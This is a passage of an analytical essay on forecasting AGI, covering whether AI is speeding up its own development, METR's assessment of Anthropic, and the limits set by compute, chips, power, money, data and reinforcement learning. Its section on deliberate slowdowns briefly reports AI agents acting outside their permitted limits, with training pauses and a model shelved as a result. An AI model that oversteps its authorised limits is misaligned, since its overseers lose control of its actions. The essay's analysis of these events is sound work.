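These figures show that very many people find the products useful for something. They are weaker evidence of generality, because a company's revenue depends on how many customers it has, how much they use the product and what it charges. A model that was excellent at programming and poor at everything else could earn a great deal, since companies spend so much on software. The doubling in the variety of tasks is better evidence of breadth, but it counts every task people attempted, whether or not the model succeeded.

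Among OpenAI's own researchers, use of agents grew faster than the agents' ability. Between May and October, the agent work per researcher rose elevenfold, from half an eight-hour workday per calendar day to 5.7 workdays. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use cost $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, a 60% increase. No measure of the agents' ability rose as fast over either period. Much of the growth came from running more agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four simultaneously on their busiest days, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

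Rapid revenue growth is an unreliable guide to how fast AI agents' ability is growing, though some forecasters extrapolate from it directly. Customers who pay by the amount of text a model processes also pay for its failed attempts. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time, they pay for about 217 attempts to get 100 completed tasks. A better agent that needed fewer attempts could bring in less revenue per completed task.

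Slow adoption is equally poor evidence of weak ability. A hospital or a bank may take years to approve a new system, connect it to its records, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Developers also restrict access. Google first offered Argon to a few cybersecurity companies, so the number of users that week would not have indicated what it could do.

Use of a model can also fall while the model stays the same. After OpenAI tightened security for Astra on 7 August, the computing power its researchers used for experiments on models of that class fell 59.2% in a week. Most of the freed computing power went to other models, whose use rose 17.2%.

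OpenAI's researchers face fewer obstacles to adopting AI agents than almost anyone. They have early access to the company's models, know how to use them, and can run them in amounts that few customers could afford. Yet in the September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what their agents wrote. The researchers may keep planning for themselves because they enjoy it or are responsible for the result, but they also told OpenAI that they were still better than the agents at judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

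## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Agents that help researchers could also speed up progress. If they make the next model arrive sooner, and that model helps even more, a forecaster who extends the growth of 2024 and 2025 will predict too late a date for AGI.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of self-improving AI to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states that the company has not reached that point.

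AI could greatly speed up research before that point, while people still run it. METR (2026) criticised the research section of Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking this possibility.

### A simple feedback model

Suppose an AI company tracks its models' capability, *C*, on an index and gains 15 points a year without help from AI. If AI multiplies the speed of its researchers' work by an uplift *U*, and nothing else limits them, then:

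points gained per year = 15 × *U*

If *U* rises to 2 and stays there, the company gains 30 points every year. That is twice as fast as before, but the pace doesn't keep increasing. Growth compounds only if uplift rises as the models improve. Say *U* starts at 1, when capability is *C*₀, and goes up by 1 for every 30 points gained:

*U* = 1 + (*C* − *C*₀) / 30

The pace now increases by about 65% a year, because every gain speeds up the gains that follow.

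Diminishing returns work against this. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further point takes more work. If the work needed per point doubles every 30 points, the uplift in this example only just offsets the extra work at first and then falls behind it.

Scarce computing power can also hold research back. An agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment might still need a week on thousands of processors. If half of a project's time originally went on running experiments, and AI speeds up only the other half, the whole project goes faster by a factor of:

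1 / (0.5 + 0.5/*U*)

However large *U* becomes, this never exceeds 2.

| Points gained per year | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Uplift rises with capability | 15 | 25 | 41 | 67 |
| The same, but experiments took half the time | 15 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
| The same, but the work per point doubles every 30 points | 15 | 16 | 15 | 13 |

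The numbers are invented, and a real company can loosen these limits by buying more processors or designing experiments that need less computing power. But they show that AI can make researchers more productive without speeding up progress. In the last row, uplift reaches 2.5 by the third year, yet progress is slower than at the start.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its conclusions on 5 November. The report, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its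 own development?*

The central measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes the company's unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous forum writer's reanalysis of METR's chart, puts the new rate at 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

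METR's overall judgment is similar but less precise. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The staff disagreed, though most of those on the project came to accept the estimate. They had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because progress depends on growing computing power and suffers from diminishing returns. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

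Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and has so far made few contributions entirely on its own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training autonomously. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

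METR also looked for limits that might stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. So the assessment is better evidence that research has sped up than that it will keep speeding up.

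### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, again with great uncertainty. The acceleration is the part of the new pace above the old one, or 0.9 if the old pace counts as 1. AI's contribution alone would therefore have raised the pace to:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

If the causes multiply each other's effects instead of adding up, the answer is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67. The choice between these methods matters much less than the uncertainty in the two estimates:

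| Total pace compared with before | Pace from AI alone if AI caused half of the acceleration | Pace from AI alone if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.00 | 2.60 |

If the low end of METR's range is right, AI has contributed no more than Greenblatt expected. The two estimates also cover different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% applies to October 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. AI's average contribution over the year was therefore probably smaller than 1.7, and its current contribution may be larger.

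Readers can't check how METR arrived at 80%. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report, which was about 100 pages long, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than METR would like. Even the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

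Salvaggio notes that the report appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. A claim that AI is speeding up its own development would appeal to investors. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic, finding in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions and saying in November that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. This is a good reason to trust METR's honesty, but it could still misread ambiguous evidence without outsiders being able to notice.

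### A jump, a catch-up or a real change of pace?

One exceptional model can make a whole trend look steeper. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of models, was nearly six points above the old trend, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it. Mythos Preview also could not have helped to build itself. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card (the safety report released with it), records that Anthropic credited human research for the improvement at the time.

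A one-time jump with Mythos seems to explain some of METR's 1.9, but not most of it. If the jump were the whole explanation, progress should have returned to its old rate afterwards. dprkay fitted a trend to METR's data that could both jump and change slope, and the slope after Mythos was still 1.63 times the earlier one. It was 1.69 times if the change of slope began ten weeks after the model first became available, to give researchers time to use it. When reasoning models appeared, Epoch AI also found a jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

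These fits depend on very few models. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a single step up with no change of pace. The unreleased models make that view hard to defend, but METR's chart includes only a handful of them. Three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Two points on the chart share their dates with public models, so dprkay thinks they are versions of the same models. If so, they add little independent information. METR's confidence interval also doesn't establish whether a single change of pace in October 2025 is the right way to describe the data. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

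The index was also less certain at the top of its range. When Mythos Preview came out, most available benchmarks were too easy for it, and few models had results on both Anthropic's internal tests and the public ones, so the link between the two was weak.

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, so it can improve quickly for a while without a lasting increase in its research speed. METR shares part of this concern and lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

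Catching up is a less convincing explanation for the later part of the trend. By November Anthropic was at the top of the public index, and a leader has few proven methods left to copy. Anthropic's old rate of about 15 points a year also doesn't look especially slow. It was close to the public frontier's rate over the same period, if points on the two indices are about the same size. The public frontier has not doubled its pace since, but the public index leaves out Anthropic's newest models, which are the main evidence for the change in Anthropic's rate.

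### More spending or better AI?

Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a similar objection, that Anthropic's growth in capability seems to come from its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster.

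METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Steady growth in that computing power could explain steady progress, but not an acceleration. Other inputs could still have contributed, including processors for small experiments and for running agents, as well as people and data. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the most important factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

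Part of this disagreement is about what to credit for faster progress. If Anthropic buys more processors and uses them to run Claude agents that look for better training methods, an economist adding up the inputs would credit any speedup to the spending, while METR would credit it to AI. Both would be right, since the work depends on both the processors and capable agents.

If faster research requires ever more spending on agents, it will slow when the money runs short. dprkay points out that by mid-August, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use was using about $7,500 worth of agents a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's own costs are a tenth of that, the spending can double only a few more times before it becomes hard to sustain. A speedup from better models, which do more with the same computing power, would last longer.

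### What the index doesn't measure

METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks because Anthropic's index consists of benchmarks whose results are easy to check. If Anthropic had recently put more of its effort into training on tasks like those in the benchmarks, the index would speed up more than the models' broader abilities, though a constant bias toward such tasks would not by itself produce an acceleration. OpenAI's record of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks shows how large the difference between benchmark performance and broader abilities can be.

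Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, includes this possibility in a model of AI progress by separating narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might keep improving at the benchmarks used in AI research while hardly improving at other valuable work. The self-improvement loop could then run quickly inside a laboratory without leading to AGI. For example, agents that excel at making training code faster would speed up the next model's training, but this would not teach them to manage a building site or settle a dispute between customers.

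The bias may sometimes go the other way. METR notes that growth in Anthropic's index has at times understated growth in the real-world effects of the company's models, perhaps because a finished job can be worth much more than a nearly finished one.

### The companies' own measures

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. This share reflects a change in how engineers work, but it doesn't measure how much faster they work. The amount of code merged per day is a better indicator of speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

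In a personal opinion piece, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done. In one standard economic model, if coding accounts for a third of research effort, eight times as much code doubles total output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa gets a figure above 2 with every model he considers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, useful code increases only fourfold, and the same calculation gives about 1.6. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no one else did.

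Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people gave quick answers and an individual's gain doesn't translate into the same gain for the company. METR (2026) had found a related problem when it surveyed people about AI tools in the spring. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because someone who can make a chart in a third of the time may make three when one would have been enough.

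Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter way to interpret claims about AI productivity gains. A true fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI help if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely for the models of the time.

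A twelvefold gain would be compatible with METR's estimate for the company. In the feedback model, if experiments originally took half of a project's time, making researchers 12 times as fast would speed up the project by a factor of only 1.85. This match doesn't confirm the polls, because assuming a different share of time spent on experiments would give a different result.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI R&D work is done by AI, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area. The tasks that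 AI can lead are probably easier than the rest, so it may contribute less than a quarter of the progress. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate work done by AI.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The later two estimates use nearly the same data, so the three figures are not independent confirmations. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November report that Anthropic had already met it.

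OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It still aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. According to *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined High as helping each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would, relative to a 2024 baseline. A model could meet that definition without being able to run a research project alone.

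Google's statements are harder to reconcile. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Yet the same blog quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". It also reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Faster releases could come from quicker testing and engineering even if researchers aren't finding better methods any faster, and neither executive gave a figure that would show whether they are.

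None of these measures allows a direct comparison between companies, but OpenAI has proposed one that might. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining has improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It doesn't depend on which benchmarks a company chooses or on anyone's judgment of whether a task succeeded. But it would miss everything that models learn from RL, which gives them much of their ability as agents.

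### Can the loop sustain itself?

Wu's model treats each feedback loop as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. For instance, suppose a 10% gain in capability makes research 8% more productive (an elasticity of 0.8), and 8% more research then improves capability by another 4% (an elasticity of 0.5). Multiplying the two elasticities gives 0.4, so each round of improvement is 40% as large as the one before. The original 10% gain is followed by gains of 4%, 1.6%, 0.64% and so on, for a total of about 17% including the original.

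A loop like this makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the gains would die out if researchers and computing power stopped adding improvements from outside the loop. If the product were 1.2 instead, the original 10% gain would lead to 12%, then 14.4%, and the gains would keep growing until the elasticities changed. AI progress can involve several such loops at once. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes one in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more computing power.

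Wu concluded from a rough calculation using existing data that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. The paper appeared in September, but METR had already published a commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on its main conclusions in July, so the calculation predates METR's findings on Anthropic's newest models.

Those findings don't overturn it. A loop with a product of only 0.4 would eventually produce an AI contribution of about 1.7. But Anthropic's loop may not have had time to produce its full effect, since a discovery made with one model's help has to go through months of training before it shows up in the next. In that case, 1.7 could be an early result of a much stronger loop.

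The change in uplift over time is more informative than its level. Claude leads far more of Anthropic's research than it did in February, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. Both are consistent with Wu's view that the loops are strengthening. But Anthropic has been hiring and buying processors while improving its models, so a rising pace alone doesn't show that the loop would continue without the extra resources. The evidence would be clearest if a company's progress kept accelerating after its staff and computing power stopped growing, but no frontier company has yet been in that position.

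## Can compute, money and data keep growing fast enough?

AI companies have improved their models partly by using several times as much computing power (compute) each year. They use it for pretraining, for RL, and for running the finished model on tasks. If the supply of chips, electricity, money or data grows more slowly, progress will slow unless better methods make up the difference.

### Effective compute

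Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, because each dollar spent on chips has recently bought about 49% more performance every year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives compute growth of about 5.2 times a year, which is consistent with the fivefold estimate.

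The fivefold rate is less reliable for the period since early 2025, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after that point. The largest training run it lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less compute. Effective compute combines both sources of growth:

growth in effective compute = growth in hardware compute × gain in efficiency

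Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a year later trains another with five times as much, 2.5 × 10²⁷. If its methods have become three times as efficient, the second run achieves what would have taken 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the old methods, so effective compute has grown 15-fold in a year.

Efficiency is much harder to measure than hardware. Published estimates of the gain range from about 3 to about 60 times a year, which would put the company's growth in effective compute between 15-fold and 300-fold. Estimates near 3 come from comparing how much compute models need to predict text equally well. Estimates near 60 come from comparing how much compute later models need to match an earlier frontier model's benchmark scores, so they also include gains from better data, better RL and distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a stronger one. This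 helps a company catch up with the frontier, but the first company to reach a new level has no stronger model to imitate, so the high estimates probably overstate how much efficiency helps the leaders.

The effect of a hardware shortage also depends on which efficiency estimate is right. Suppose every tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, and growth in hardware compute slows from 5x a year to 2.5x. Progress would continue at 74% of its old pace if efficiency triples each year, and at 88% if it rises 60-fold. The real slowdown could be larger, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

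### Chips and memory

Frontier companies have increased their compute faster than chipmakers have increased supply. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

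Leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, two companies with a combined 20% share would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. By then they could grow hardly any faster than the whole industry.

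Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute, but they are approaching a limit. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company could do better by starting later with newer chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach nine months in about 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029.

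The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these trends imply 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the observed rate. Once runs stop getting longer, that growth would fall to about 3.3-fold a year unless companies build faster or train across several sites.

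An older Epoch AI report found that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, and would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor that GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that size in early 2029. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for new chips, it would get there in about 2032. Chip supply is therefore likely to slow the growth of training compute before 2030, but not stop it.

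Shortages of memory and advanced packaging (the process of joining memory to processors) held back AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now accounts for 63% of AI chip component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

Agents need a lot of memory. For every token a model generates, the chips have to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far. Many users can share one reading of the parameters, but each user has a separate record, and an agent's record is long. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens a second Nvidia's newest chips, as of late 2025, could together generate with a large open model. The estimate was 20 billion for inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for inputs of 128,000.

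The same analysis found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Its demand figures are rough, partly because they come from totals that mix large and small models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a later finding, from November, that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold growth is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

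AI companies might still have enough automated researchers even if customers faced a shortage. The memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A company would need only a small share of that memory to run a million agents for its own research, though their experiments would also need compute.

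### Electric power

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest single site is close to one gigawatt, and the size of the largest site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. If that continued until late 2030, the largest site would need about 28 gigawatts, comparable to what the whole industry draws today.

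Training compute can grow faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Companies can also divide a training run among several sites, so no single place has to supply all the electricity. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which leaves time for a few more rounds of construction by 2030. Epoch AI expects the main trends in compute, cost and power to continue until then, with power making expansion harder and affecting where companies build, but not stopping it.

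### Money

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion before it opens. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend $770 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reports that analysts' consensus forecast for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

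These companies' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown about 23%, as The Decoder reports from Epoch AI's figures. The trends were due to cross around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment website, reports that spending had already begun to exceed cash flow in the second. If the two were equal in mid-2026 and kept growing at the same rates, the companies would soon depend heavily on outside money:

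| Year | Capital spending (2026 = 1) | Operating cash flow (2026 = 1) | Share of spending from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2027 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 28% |
| 2028 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 2030 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 73% |

Companies can fund capital spending by borrowing, selling shares or using their reserves. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% in a year to $148.5 billion, but the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

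Analysts disagree about whether financing is already the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing fourfold a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI as among the fastest ever for companies of their size, which makes investors more willing to fund them.

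The Information, a technology publication, names capital as the primary bottleneck and cites projections that about $7 trillion of investment could be needed by 2030. It drew on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out computing power and must raise money before they can build. These companies do have difficulty raising money, but that is weaker evidence that capital limits Google or Anthropic.

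Money becomes a much tighter limit once frontier companies can no longer increase their share of existing compute. Chips improve by 49% per dollar each year, so the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 every year to keep compute growing fourfold. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is nearly a fifth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, fourfold growth will end before 2030 for lack of money. Companies could still train better models after that on a fixed annual budget, because each year's spending would add to the chips they already had.

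### Text and training environments

A common rule for pretraining is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Under these assumptions, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens, 55 times as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on. Epoch AI considered the supply of data, chips and power in its report on 2030 and still found a run of that size likely to be feasible. Developers can repeat good text, use images and video, or generate new material with models, though low-quality additions help less.

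The need for text may also grow more slowly than total compute. Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that growth in pretraining had stalled and companies had turned to RL and test-time compute instead.

RL needs a steady supply of new environments to replace those that models have mastered. The replacements must be harder, which usually makes them slower to run and more difficult to score. Generating environments automatically helps with software, but not with work whose quality nobody can check reliably. None of the analyses described here gives a date when environments will run short. In fields such as management or original research, a shortage of environments may be the first limit on progress, even if chips remain plentiful.

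### Does reinforcement learning get too expensive?

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL gives much less improvement per unit of compute than its early results suggested. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Multiplying test-time compute by 100 raised the model's score on a version of the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this estimate, showing that a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and o3 raised scores from about 26% to 88%.

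RL was still a bargain at first because companies had used so little of it. Suppose RL starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and pretraining stays the same:

| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

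Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in RL compute improves results about as much as tripling test-time compute. The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the company's training compute, but the last adds about nine times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute already matched its pretraining compute by July 2025.

In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before scaling up RL stopped being cheap. He estimated that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute. Companies could still increase test-time compute, but they would pay for it every time someone used the model, rather than once as with training.

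Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because the charts contain few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. RL methods have also probably improved since o1 and o3. In one much smaller experiment, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute. Doubling the gain would be enough for RL to scale as well as test-time compute did in Ord's comparison.

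Results since then don't show the slowdown Ord expected. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising by at least 14 points a year. His account of RL could still be right, because he allowed for another jump or two and companies may have improved their models in other ways. The larger size of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that Anthropic was scaling up pretraining again. Companies keep their RL compute secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from each source.

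### The price of a token and the price of a task

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, but customers care about the total cost of a finished task. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach the same score. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost still fell to about a third. That is equivalent to a fivefold fall over a full year, at the low end of Epoch AI's rough estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

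Epoch AI's other answer to Ord is that the expense he describes would be real for the newest abilities, but falling prices would make it temporary for each of them. If prices fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score fell rapidly in several fields, including mathematics and software engineering. But they warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models.

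The price of reaching a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of useful work, because distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be less reliable elsewhere. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark, but Epoch AI now considers those figures poor evidence, partly because they leave out reasoning models.

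An agent's cost per task can also rise because the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. Suppose an agent does a two-hour job for $10 that a person would do for $200, and a later agent does a 20-hour job for $100 that a person would do for $2,000. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but the agent still costs 5% as much as the person. Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable increases in test-time compute.

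Scarcity can push prices up in the short run. The hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If demand keeps outgrowing supply, the newest models may become more expensive to use, while the abilities of older models continue to get cheaper.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies can also pause training or shelve a release even when they have enough compute and money. In August 2026, after its agents acted outside their permitted limits, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some RL training of its newest models and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned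 for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses had little visible effect on the best public models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, November's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about six points above September's GPT-6 Astra, a gain that usually takes five or six months. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled over a period that included the company's own pause. However, better models might have arrived even sooner without the pauses, and release dates don't show when training resumed.

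A short pause has a limited effect because the other inputs keep growing. New chips continue to arrive, and researchers can work on other models, as OpenAI's researchers did when it restricted work on Astra. If time horizons double every four months, even losing two full months would leave a company's models with time horizons only about 30% shorter than otherwise. Permanent restrictions could matter more. If stricter safeguards cut the rate of progress by a fifth, a milestone 30 months away would take seven and a half months longer. The frontier would slow by that much only if all the leading companies accepted similar restrictions, since otherwise a rival could take the lead.

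## Which human abilities do current systems still lack?

More compute brings AGI closer only if it improves the abilities current systems lack. Critics have named several, including judgment, learning on the job, original ideas, an understanding of the physical world and reliability. These claims are most useful when they predict failure at a particular task, because researchers can then test them.

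### Judgment without quick feedback

A scientist who picks a poor research question may not find out for a year, so RL gives models far less practice at choosing questions than at writing code.

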